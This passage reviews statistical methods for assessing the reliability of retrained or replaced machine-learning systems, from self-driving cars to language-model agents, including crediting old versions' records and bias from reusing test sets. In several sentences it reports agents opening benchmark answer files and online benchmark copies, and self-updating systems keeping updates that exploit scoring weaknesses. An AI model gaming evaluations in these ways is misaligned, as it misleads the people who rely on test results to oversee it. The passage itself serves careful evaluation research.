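How much this objection matters depends on which failure a company wants to predict. A disengagement is close to a robotaxi stopping and calling for help, but the disengagement rate is at best indirect evidence of how often the car will injure someone.

Zhao and colleagues also object that a falling trend in failures doesn't mean every update was an improvement. Littlewood had made this point about ordinary software, and they think it applies even more strongly to cars that depend on machine learning. The forecast made just after the latest update matters most for safety, but a growth model can't reflect a bad update until failures occur.

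Suppose a forecast puts the median distance to the next disengagement at 7,500 miles, and then an update makes the car fail ten times as often. The next disengagement will probably come within about 750 miles. Under the old forecast, that had a 7% chance of happening, so one early failure wouldn't be very alarming. Three failures within 2,250 miles would be alarming, because the chance of that was only about 1 in 800. Waiting for three failures may be acceptable if they are disengagements with a human driver ready to take over, but not if they are fatal crashes.

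### A forecast as a prior

Zhao and colleagues do see a legitimate use for growth models in a safety argument. An assessor could use the model's forecast as a prior for the new version's failure rate, then update it with that version's test results. Failures of earlier versions would then influence the conclusion without being counted as runs of the new version.

They see two practical difficulties. First, the records would have to measure dangerous behaviour, so someone would need to remove unnecessary takeovers and add hazards that nobody noticed. Better monitoring and log analysis might make this possible. Second, the forecast would have to be well calibrated at the confidence level the assessor wants to use. If a model is used repeatedly to set upper limits on the failure rate with 99% confidence, those limits should hold at least 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth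 models at such high levels, and the check is difficult because people can observe the distance to the next failure but not the failure rate itself.

To justify a prior for a new version, the relevant forecasts are those made just after an update. About five of Waymo's 528 disengagements should fall outside a 99% forecast, which would allow a rough check if all the forecasts were relevant, but most concern a car whose software hadn't changed since the previous disengagement. Even if a company had made 20 major updates and every forecast made just after one had proved correct, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong forecasts would still be 14%, far too high to support 99% confidence in the twenty-first.

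Evidence that the developer's updates reliably make the system safer would help more. Zhao and colleagues call for an empirical argument that they do, but admit that it may be infeasible. They suggest that the argument might be easier to make with restrictions on training, simulator tests before each release, and tests based on old failures that every new version must pass.

### A retrained image classifier

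Road data mix the effects of retraining with those of routes and drivers, but a laboratory experiment can hold the other conditions constant. *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience* (Faddi and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment, which Pan and colleagues summarise. The researchers trained an image classifier on the CIFAR10 photographs, attacked it with altered images and repeatedly retrained it. One attack shifted the pixels in a single step in the direction most likely to cause an error, and the other used many smaller steps. They counted each misclassified image in an attacked batch as a failure.

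The growth models tracked the failures better when they included the conditions of each round, such as the strength and mix of the attacks and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Accuracy could fall and then recover as retraining continued. A curve that only improves can't represent such a fall, and an assessor who stopped during one would have approved a version worse than an earlier one.

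Including the conditions helps explain past failures, but a forecast also requires knowing the conditions of the next round. The researchers knew them because they chose the attacks, but a developer whose attackers choose their own methods doesn't. The failures also came from deliberate attacks, so even a good forecast of them wouldn't give the failure rate on ordinary photographs.

### Successive releases of language models

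*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared agents built on 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over about two years, up to mid-2026. The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

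They ran every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, injected tool faults and changed data formats. Their overall reliability score is the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

- Consistency, which measures whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness, which measures how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when the conditions change.
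- Predictability, which measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its successes and failures.

Accuracy rose steadily across releases, but the reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The team reports on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

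The score behind this finding deliberately excludes how often the agent succeeds. For a task with observed success rate *p̂*, the outcome consistency is (2*p̂* − 1)². With five runs, it is 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and one with 79.1% accuracy has 0.81. If a failure means a task not completed, the failure rate fell substantially over the two years, and a growth model fitted to accuracy would show growth.

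Rabanser and colleagues also found that models improved at very different rates on different kinds of failure. Newer models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks less often, and their average confidence came closer to their real success rate, but their outcomes on repeated runs didn't become much more consistent. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at identifying which tasks they had failed. A growth curve for completed tasks would therefore be a poor guide to these other failures, and an assessor needs a separate record for each kind that matters.

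A list of commercial releases is also a weak substitute for a repair history. A new release may come from a fresh training run on different data, in which case it repairs no particular fault in the old model. The 15 models differ in size and maker as well as date. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so the order in which a company releases large and small models can affect the trend.

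The tests changed too. When the team audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had opened copies of the benchmark online. It blocked access to both and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. An assessor who tested an old release before such changes and a new one after them would be measuring changes in the test as well as in the model.

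### Measuring what an update broke

Average scores can't reveal regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't. Suppose an old version completes 800 of 1,000 tasks and its successor completes 850. The successor may have gained 60 tasks and lost 10, or gained 150 and lost 100. In the earlier formula, *b* is 1.25% in the first case and 12.5% in the second. The two updates look equally good on a chart of accuracy, but the second breaks more tasks that customers may rely on and is a much worse basis for predicting the next update.

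To tell them apart, testers have to run both versions on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. One run per task is often too few because agents are inconsistent. If an unchanged agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, two single-run tests will disagree on about a third of the tasks. About 16% will seem to have regressed, and another 16% will seem to have been fixed.

Repeated runs make the comparison much clearer. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing it five times in a row, so five successes followed by five failures is good evidence of a regression. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend rerunning benchmarks at regular intervals, because an agent's reliability may decline when the databases, tools or websites it uses change.

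### Systems that update themselves

Some systems may soon decide for themselves when to retrain and which changes to keep. Pan and colleagues treat every lasting self-update as a repair that needs requalification. They also ask for independent testers, because a system that selects its own updates may keep one that exploits a weakness in the scoring and does the real task no better. They would compare the failure record before and after the update and require a human to confirm any change with serious consequences.

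Comparing failure rates before and after an update takes many runs. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, testers need roughly 1,900 runs of each version. If the old version has run so often that its failure rate is practically known, about 900 runs of the new one are enough. Old runs are valuable here because they provide a baseline, and the comparison doesn't require assuming that the new version behaves like the old one.

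More reliable systems require longer tests. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about ten times as many runs as detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. A system that updates itself often may replace the version under test long before testers can finish those runs.

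## How much credit can a new version take from the one it replaces?

An old version's runs could shorten the new version's test, but only if an assessor can decide how much they should count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that assessors often either reuse such evidence in full or discard it. Several methods give partial credit instead.

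### Discounting old runs

Discounting gives every old run a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose the assessor of the refund agent starts with a flat prior, adds version B's record (6 failures in 600 runs) at weight *w*, and then adds version C's 300 runs without a failure. The expected failure probability for C is

(1 + 6*w*)/(302 + 600*w*)

| Weight of B's runs | They count as | Expected failure probability of C | 95% chance that it is below |
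|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 failures in 300 runs | 0.66% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 6 failures in 600 runs | 0.78% | 1.3% |

Counting B's runs raises the estimate for C here, because B failed more often than C has so far. If B had also completed its 600 runs without a failure, counting them at half weight would have lowered the estimate for C to 0.17%.

A fixed weight works badly when the old record is very long. Suppose B had failed 600 times in 60,000 runs. Even at a weight of 0.1, those runs would count as 6,000, the estimate for C would be 0.97%, and C's own 300 runs would hardly affect it. The extra runs make the estimate for B more precise, but they provide no information about how much C differs from B, which is the assessor's main uncertainty.

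### Estimating how similar versions are

A hierarchical model estimates from data how much versions differ. It treats each version's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution with an unknown spread. If earlier versions had nearly equal rates, the estimated spread is small and their results strongly influence the estimate for the new version. That influence shrinks as the earlier rates get further apart.

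This also limits what a long record can contribute. Suppose an assessor knew that B fails in exactly 1% of runs, and that the failure rates of new versions scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Under a common family of priors, this knowledge carries as much weight as observing about 2 failures in 200 runs of the new version. More runs of B would not add to that weight, because its failure rate is already known.

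The spread in failure rates between versions is hard to estimate from only a few versions. A and B failed in 5% and 1% of runs. Even if those rates were exact and the logarithms of versions' failure rates followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the spread would be so wide that a typical version could differ from the average by a factor of 1.7 or by a factor of more than a million billion. Ten versions with the same scatter would narrow the range to between 2.2 and 8. With only two or three versions, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior the assessor chose for the spread.

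Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, raise this objection to the hierarchical models that some nuclear assessors use. They also point out that the old systems must be comparable to the new one, which is hard to show for software. Another problem for the refund agent is that the model treats the versions as exchangeable, so it pulls the estimate for C towards A's 5% as well as B's 1%, although the developers built C to be better than both. Adding a trend would fix this but would also bring in the assumptions of a growth model.

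### Conservative Bayesian inference

Both methods need a complete prior, which an assessor can seldom defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* introduced in 2011, needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. Its result is the worst conclusion given by any prior compatible with those beliefs.

Suppose the assessor assumes only a 50% chance that version C fails in at most 0.1% of runs, and wants to know how confident to be that C fails in less than 1%. The worst prior consistent with this assumption puts half its probability at 0.1% and the other half just above 1%. After 300 runs without a failure, this prior gives 94% confidence.

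The worst prior puts the doubtful half at a failure rate just over 1%, because that is the unacceptable rate the tests have the most trouble excluding. 300 clean runs would practically rule out a system that fails, say, 20% of the time.

The worst-case prior depends on the question, so an assessor who wants the expected failure probability needs a different one from an assessor who wants the confidence in a bound. In their 2020 paper on self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic.

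### The no-worse belief

When a new version replaces an old one, the assessor often believes the new one is probably at least as good. Regulators of medical devices and railways rely on similar ideas. Littlewood and colleagues formalized the assessor's belief as the no-worse belief, in which the assessor gives probability *c* to the claim that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.

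Suppose the old failure probability is known to be *p*. If the new version is no worse, it fails with probability *p* at most. If it is worse, nothing in the assessor's beliefs stops it from failing every time. The expected failure probability can therefore be as high as

*cp* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.99, this is 1.1%, or eleven times the old rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the new version always fails.

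A few tests remove most of this extreme pessimism. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails in at most 0.1% of runs and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The table shows the new system's worst-case expected failure probability.

| Failure-free runs of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
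| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The figure never falls below 0.1%, however long the new system runs without failing. The assessor considers it possible that the old and new systems both fail in exactly 0.1% of runs, and no finite test can rule that out.

The same limit applies to the refund agent. If B's failure rate is exactly 1% and *c* is 0.9, the worst-case expected rate for C after 300 clean runs is 1.01%. With a flat prior, C's own runs gave an expected rate of 0.33%. Believing that C is no worse than B is not a reason to think C is better, so a team that wants credit for an improvement needs a belief about how large the improvement is.

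The limit falls if the assessor can argue that the old system may be much better than 0.1%. An assessor who gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults can reach a worst-case figure of 0.0037% after 10,000 clean runs of the new one. Such a belief may be defensible for simple protection software. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* supports it with long failure-free records from several earlier systems built by the same development process. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines a belief that a system may be fault-free with the record from before a change. An assessor can't use this argument for a learned system whose old version has failed, as B did six times.

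### Why the old version's distribution is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using everything known about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new version is optimistic once testing begins, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. That certainty might make the prior seem cautious.

Knowing that a new version is no worse than the old one does not justify giving it the old one's prior. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail in 0.01% or 10% of runs. If the new version has the same prior, 100 runs without a failure practically rule out the 10% rate, and the expected failure probability drops to 0.01%. But suppose the change would have turned a 10% system into a 1% system and left a 0.01% system alone. The new version is then certainly no worse, but a system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs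 without a failure. After 100 clean runs, there is still a 27% chance that the new version has the 1% failure rate. Its expected failure probability is 0.28%, about 27 times as high as with the old system's prior.

The improvement turned a terrible system, which tests would quickly expose, into a mediocre one that could pass them. The old distribution is the worst case before testing but not afterwards, because some of the new system's possible faults are now harder to detect.

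The gap between the worst case and the estimate based on the old distribution grows with testing. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.1% and *c* is 1. After 10,000 clean runs, the estimate is 0.0083% with the old distribution as the prior and 0.0138% in the worst case. After 100,000 clean runs, the worst case is about three times the estimate from the old distribution.

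### Two versions of a self-driving car

Littlewood and colleagues update their estimate using only tests of the new system. Zhao and colleagues also let the old version's record count directly. They ask how far a new version of a self-driving car must drive before an assessor can be 95% confident that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, the human rate was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, or about one death per 92 million miles.

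The assessor starts with three beliefs. The old version has a 90% chance of meeting an engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times better than human drivers. No car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The new version has probability *c* of being no worse than the old one.

The worst prior compatible with these beliefs contains only three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior probability | Old version's rate | New version's rate |
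|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | *c* − 0.1 | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Both are slightly too dangerous | 0.1 | just above 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | just above 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The old one is nearly perfect and the new one slightly too dangerous | 1 − *c* | 10⁻¹⁵ | just above 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ |

To find the confidence after any number of fatality-free miles, the assessor multiplies each row's prior probability by the chance that both records would be clean, then divides the top row's result by the sum of all three.

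For a single version, with the same 90% belief in the goal, the assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million for a standard test that uses no prior. The table shows how many miles the new version must drive if the old one has already driven 69 million without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues give the figures in the last column for *c* = 1, 0.99 and 0.8, and the rest come from solving their formula.

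| *c* | New miles needed with no old record | New miles needed after 69 million old miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | none |
| 0.99 | 79 million | about 19 million |
| 0.9 | 144 million | 117 million |
| 0.8 | 194 million | about 170 million |

(For *c* = 0.8, the formula gives 177 million. Zhao and colleagues appear to have read their figure from a graph.)

Credit for the old record falls quickly as doubt about the change increases. The 69 million old miles replace 69 million new ones when *c* is 1 and 60 million when it is 0.99, but only 28 million when it is 0.9 and 17 million when it is 0.8. The old miles can show that the old version isn't too dangerous, but only miles driven by the new version can rule out the possibility in the bottom row of the prior, where the old version was excellent and the update spoiled it.

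A new version with *c* = 0.8 needs 170 million miles, while the old one needed only 69 million by itself. This is because the assessor had a direct 90% belief that the old version met the goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse. An assessor with an independent reason to trust the new version, such as a verified emergency-braking system, should state it as a further belief.

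The theorem requires that neither version has any recorded failures. This condition is realistic for fatalities, which are rare, but most old versions of language-model agents have failed many times.

### How more old evidence can require more testing

With *c* = 0.99, the new version needs no testing if the old one has driven between about 93 million and about 14 billion fatality-free miles. Beyond that, the new version needs testing again, and the amount grows with the old version's mileage. After 100 billion fatality-free miles by the old version, the new one would need about 870 million.

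Zhao and colleagues explain this through the worst prior. A car that exactly meets the engineering goal has about a 22% chance of driving 14 billion miles without causing a death, whereas a nearly perfect car is almost certain to do so. The record is therefore evidence that the old version was nearly perfect, but under the worst prior, a nearly perfect old version is always followed by a new version that is slightly too dangerous.

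No fleet has driven close to 14 billion miles on one version, but the same effect can appear much sooner with less demanding goals. Suppose an agent's failure rate must be below 1% of requests, its developers aimed for 0.01%, and the assessor's beliefs are otherwise the same. The testing requirement would return after the old version had handled about 15,000 requests without failure, which a busy shop could receive in a month.

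*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces the paradox to an ambiguity in the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. An assessor may believe that a system from a better development process is usually better than one from a worse process. This belief is about typical systems, so an unusually good old system might still be better than its replacement. Or the assessor may believe that the new version has probability *c* of being no worse, whatever the old version's true failure rate is. The paper calls this second belief unconditional improvement.

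Unconditional improvement removes the paradox. As the old version's record grows, confidence in the new version rises and then levels off. If the new version hasn't run at all, the limit is *c*, so an assessor with *c* = 0.99 can approach 99% confidence. An assessor with *c* = 0.92 can't get past 92% on the old version's record alone. To reach 95%, that assessor would need about 47 million fatality-free miles by the new version, even with an unlimited old record.

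One example of unconditional improvement is adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. The new system can then fail dangerously only where the old one did, unless the designers made a mistake. Retraining is different, because the better the old version was, the more likely retraining is to have made it worse. The possibility behind the paradox is therefore realistic for a retrained model, and an assessor shouldn't assume unconditional improvement just to get rid of the paradox.

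### The same car in a new city

The same mathematics applies if the car stays unchanged and its surroundings change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, and the assessor is 99% sure that a second city's roads are no more dangerous for it. The car then needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in the second city. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

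Such beliefs can be badly wrong. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the inertial platform, part of the guidance system, which engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. The belief that Ariane 5 would place no greater demands on the platform was false, and the new rocket's first flight failed in 1996.

In their August 2026 paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a car that has driven in a city in winter. The assessor wants to use that record for the summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain in poor light, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which is the reason for choosing a *c* of 0.9. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer.

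The paper reports that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%. It equates the winter scenarios to about 120 summer ones, so each old (winter) run is worth roughly an eighth of a new (summer) one.

The confidence figures appear too high for a worst case, because at least one prior satisfies the stated beliefs and gives lower confidence. It assigns 70% probability to a car that just meets the 1-in-10,000 target in both seasons, and 10% to each of three others: one that is perfect in winter but just misses the target in summer, one that just misses it in both seasons, and one that always fails in winter but meets the target in summer. This prior gives 83% confidence without the winter record and 85% with it.

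The value of 0.9 also needs more support. If the car fails ten times as often in difficult scenarios as in ordinary ones, the drop in the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9% cuts its failure rate by about 20%. But if summer brings more cyclists and the car fails 50% more often in ordinary scenarios, that reduction disappears. The two percentages don't show whether this happens. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so it offers no value of *c* for a retrained model.

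Developmental tests that are deliberately harder than real use can sometimes count towards a reliability estimate in the same way. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider a test in which the types of demand that a system tends to fail on are more frequent than in real use, but each type is equally difficult. The failure rate in use should then be no higher than in the test. The value of *c* depends on whether the testers correctly identified the difficult types and reproduced them faithfully.

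### What could justify a value of *c* for a retrained model?

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which an assessor had quantified the belief that a new version is no worse than the old one. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest that *c* = 0.5 would be cautious, since repairs help more often than they harm. But in the self-driving example, *c* = 0.5 would require about 300 million miles from the new version, even with 69 million from the old one. A standard test that ignores the old version requires 275 million, so a *c* this low gives no useful credit.

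Salako and colleagues propose basing *c* on how often similar changes have made a system worse. For a retrained model, the developer can use the record of its own earlier updates. Twenty harmless updates support a *c* of only about 0.86, and a *c* of 0.99 requires about 300. The developer must also have tested each update enough to notice harm, which can take thousands of runs. The past updates should also resemble the new one, so a record of small nightly adjustments is a poor guide to a complete retraining on new data.

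Directly comparing the two versions may be more practical. Suppose the refund team gives B and C the same 1,000 new requests. C correctly handles nine that B got wrong and gets one wrong that B handled correctly. With a flat prior on the share of these differences that favor B, the probability that C is no worse than B is 99.4%. If C had corrected six of B's errors and made four new ones, the probability would be only 73%.

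The comparison must use new requests, because the team retrained C on B's known failures and C would probably do well on those. If the assessor uses C's results to set *c*, the same results can't also count as new test runs. The method doesn't work for a car that causes a death once in 100 million miles, since neither version would produce enough fatalities to compare.

The design of the change can also support a high *c*. If the developers leave the model unchanged and only add a gate that blocks refunds above the purchase price, a *c* close to 1 is reasonable for wrongful payments but harder to justify for wrongful refusals.

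### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

The expected failure probability of 1.1% assumes that an update has a 1% chance of making a system fail every time, which nobody really believes. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their results may sometimes be too conservative to use directly. In one example with *c* = 0.9, the worst-case expected failure probability falls to 0.0114% only after 100,000 clean runs. A standard test would need only about 40,000 to give that value as a 99% upper bound, although an upper bound is not quite the same as an expected value.

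Too much pessimism can also do harm. Suppose an old system fails in 0.1% of runs and its replacement is 99% likely to be no worse. An operator who acts on the pessimistic estimate of 1.1% for the replacement will keep the old system, even if the replacement would have prevented accidents.

The best remedy is usually to add a belief that the assessor can defend. Ten clean runs lower the 1.1% to about 0.14%. Another option is a backup claim that still limits the failure probability if the main claim is wrong. Lorenzo Strigini, who helped develop these methods, discussed this option in a workshop talk. If the assessor can show that even a bad update would fail in at most 5% of runs, the worst-case expected failure probability before any testing is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%. Strigini (2025) notes that a backup claim limits the initial risk but stops helping after a while.

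Littlewood and colleagues also suggest using the worst case to check more optimistic estimates. An assessor can calculate how large *c* must be to support a claim, then judge whether that value is defensible. For example, a team might claim that its new car needs only 19 million more miles because of the old version's record. That claim requires a *c* of 0.99, so the team should be able to explain why fewer than 1 in 100 such updates would do harm.

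A worst-case calculation can still give too much confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the monitor's log contains two failures but not their types, a worst-case analysis that ignores the types can give more confidence than one that includes them. The result is the worst case only for the evidence and statistical model used.

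Their remedy is to repeat the analysis for every possible split (two false alarms, one of each, or two missed dangers) and report the lowest confidence. This matters for old versions because developers often improve their logging over time, so the oldest records may be the least detailed. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates, unless the assessor uses a model that accounts for the update.

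## What happens when the tests were used to train or choose the system?

The methods for giving an old version partial credit all treat the new version's own test results as fair evidence. Version C's 300 clean runs would not be fair evidence if the refund team had used the same 300 requests to build or choose C. That could happen in three ways:

- The requests entered the training data, so C may have learned the answers. Researchers call this contamination.
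- The developers saw the scores and kept adjusting C's prompts or training until the scores improved. This is adaptive reuse of a test set.
- The developers tested several snapshots on the requests and released the one with the best score.

The configuration may be exactly right and the requests may match the operational profile, yet the score will still tend to be too good.

### The best of twenty snapshots

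Suppose training produces twenty snapshots that each fail on 2% of requests. The team tests each one on 300 requests and picks the snapshot with the fewest failures. A snapshot will fail 6 times on average, but some will fail fewer times by chance. The chosen snapshot has more than *k* failures only if all twenty do. If *F*(*k*) is the chance that one snapshot has *k* failures or fewer, the chance that the chosen snapshot has *k* or fewer is therefore 1 − (1 − *F*(*k*))²⁰.

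| Failures in 300 runs | Chance that one given snapshot does this well | Chance that the best of twenty does this well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 1 or fewer | 1.7% | 28% |
| 2 or fewer | 6.0% | 71% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% | 96% |

On average, the best snapshot shows 2.0 failures in 300 runs, or 0.67%, a third of its true failure rate. The upper bound can also be too low. One failure in 300 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%, below the true 2%. A single snapshot chosen in advance would produce a bound below the true rate 1.7% of the time, but the best of twenty does so 28% of the time.

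Testing the chosen snapshot on 300 new requests removes the bias, because luck on the old requests doesn't carry over. The new test will show 6 failures on average. Longer tests reduce the bias. With 3,000 runs per snapshot, the best one would show about 46 failures (1.5%) instead of 60 (2%). The bias is also smaller if all the snapshots face the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones, because their scores then differ less by luck.

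Real snapshots differ in quality, so picking the one with the best score often finds a better system. If ten of the snapshots fail in 1% of runs and ten in 3%, the winner will almost certainly be one of the ten better ones. But it will show only about 0.7 failures on average, or 0.24% of runs, which is about a quarter of its actual 1% failure rate. The team is right to choose a snapshot by its score, but it shouldn't report the winning score as the failure rate.

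Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions of oil leases in which the highest bidder tended to be the company that had most overestimated the oil. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures the effect on language-model leaderboards and treats it separately from the question of whether a difference chosen in advance exceeds the noise. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes stating the search budget and reporting how well the whole procedure of searching and then deploying the winner performs on fresh data. If twenty snapshots each have a true failure rate of 2%, that figure is 2% no matter how many of them the team tries.

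### When each score guides the next change

Adaptive reuse of a test can inflate a score much more than picking the highest scorer does. Suppose a test has 300 yes-or-no questions, and somebody submits 100 sheets of coin flips and learns the score of each. The best sheet will get about 57% right. If they then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, the sheets will average only about 52%, but a majority vote of all 100 will get about 68% right. On new questions, the same vote would get about 50%.

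Nobody develops a product this way, but a team that keeps every prompt change that raises the score is doing something similar on a small scale. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists other examples, including tuning a training program's settings and using test results to decide when to stop training.

They propose a reusable holdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can query the holdout, the data set aside for testing, only through a program. If a system scores about as well on the holdout as on the training data, the program reports only that. If the two scores differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that keep any single record from having much effect on the answers to questions about a data set. Developers therefore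 learn almost nothing about any single test case, so they can't tailor the system to it.

The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the developers don't overfit more than a limited number of times. That limit grows with the square of the holdout's size. The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the developers have no other access to them.

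In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for public competitions. Entrants see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so entrants can't build on small gains that come from luck. With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the worst-case error grows roughly as (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it grows with the square root of *k*. The rule allows any number of submissions, chosen in any way, but its error bound requires independent test cases and covers only the best score so far.

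These guarantees are weak at the low failure rates that matter for reliability. Blum and Hardt's theorem requires about 40 million test cases to give 95% confidence that the score is within one percentage point after 100 submissions. That is a worst case, and the Ladder showed only a small bias when they attacked it in an experiment. By contrast, 300 fresh runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that one frozen candidate's failure rate is below 1%.

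The Ladder's protection also weakens when developers see several scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the extra test data needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria scored, until the amount again rises with the square root of the number of submissions. Its attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirm the weakness but don't show how often it arises in ordinary development.

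### Less overfitting than researchers feared

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited competitions run by the company Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data causes overfitting. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part determine the winner.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public cases, another drew all its recordings from seven people, and a third hadn't been split at random.

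Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. They took new pictures from the same sources and followed the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They considered three possible causes: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the old and new images, and sampling error, which was too small to explain the drop.

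The newest models lost the fewest points, and the ranking hardly changed. If adaptation to the test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because the test set had been in use longest when researchers tuned them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

This is more reassuring for comparing models than for estimating a failure rate. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its failure rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Whatever caused the drop, the old test set ranked the models correctly but understated the failure rate on the new one. An error of one percentage point is minor for a classifier that is right 55% of the time, as in one of the Kaggle competitions, but it would double a failure rate of 1%. Most of the Kaggle test sets also had thousands or hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas tests of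 software agents may have fewer than a hundred tasks.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also found that the damage varies. In about 60% of tuning runs, it found no cases where tuning had chosen settings that scored better in validation but worse on new data. Averaging over repeated splits of the data reduced the problem in the other runs.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants there and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had tested 27 before its Llama 4 release.

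To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with 95% intervals of roughly ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap was ordinary noise because the intervals overlap. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. If 27 identical models had intervals this wide, the best would score about 21 points above its true level.

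Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but they report it inconsistently: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. In LMArena's own simulation, the bias was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. The bias from luck alone was therefore probably nearer to 10 or 20 points than to 100, which is enough to change a close ranking.

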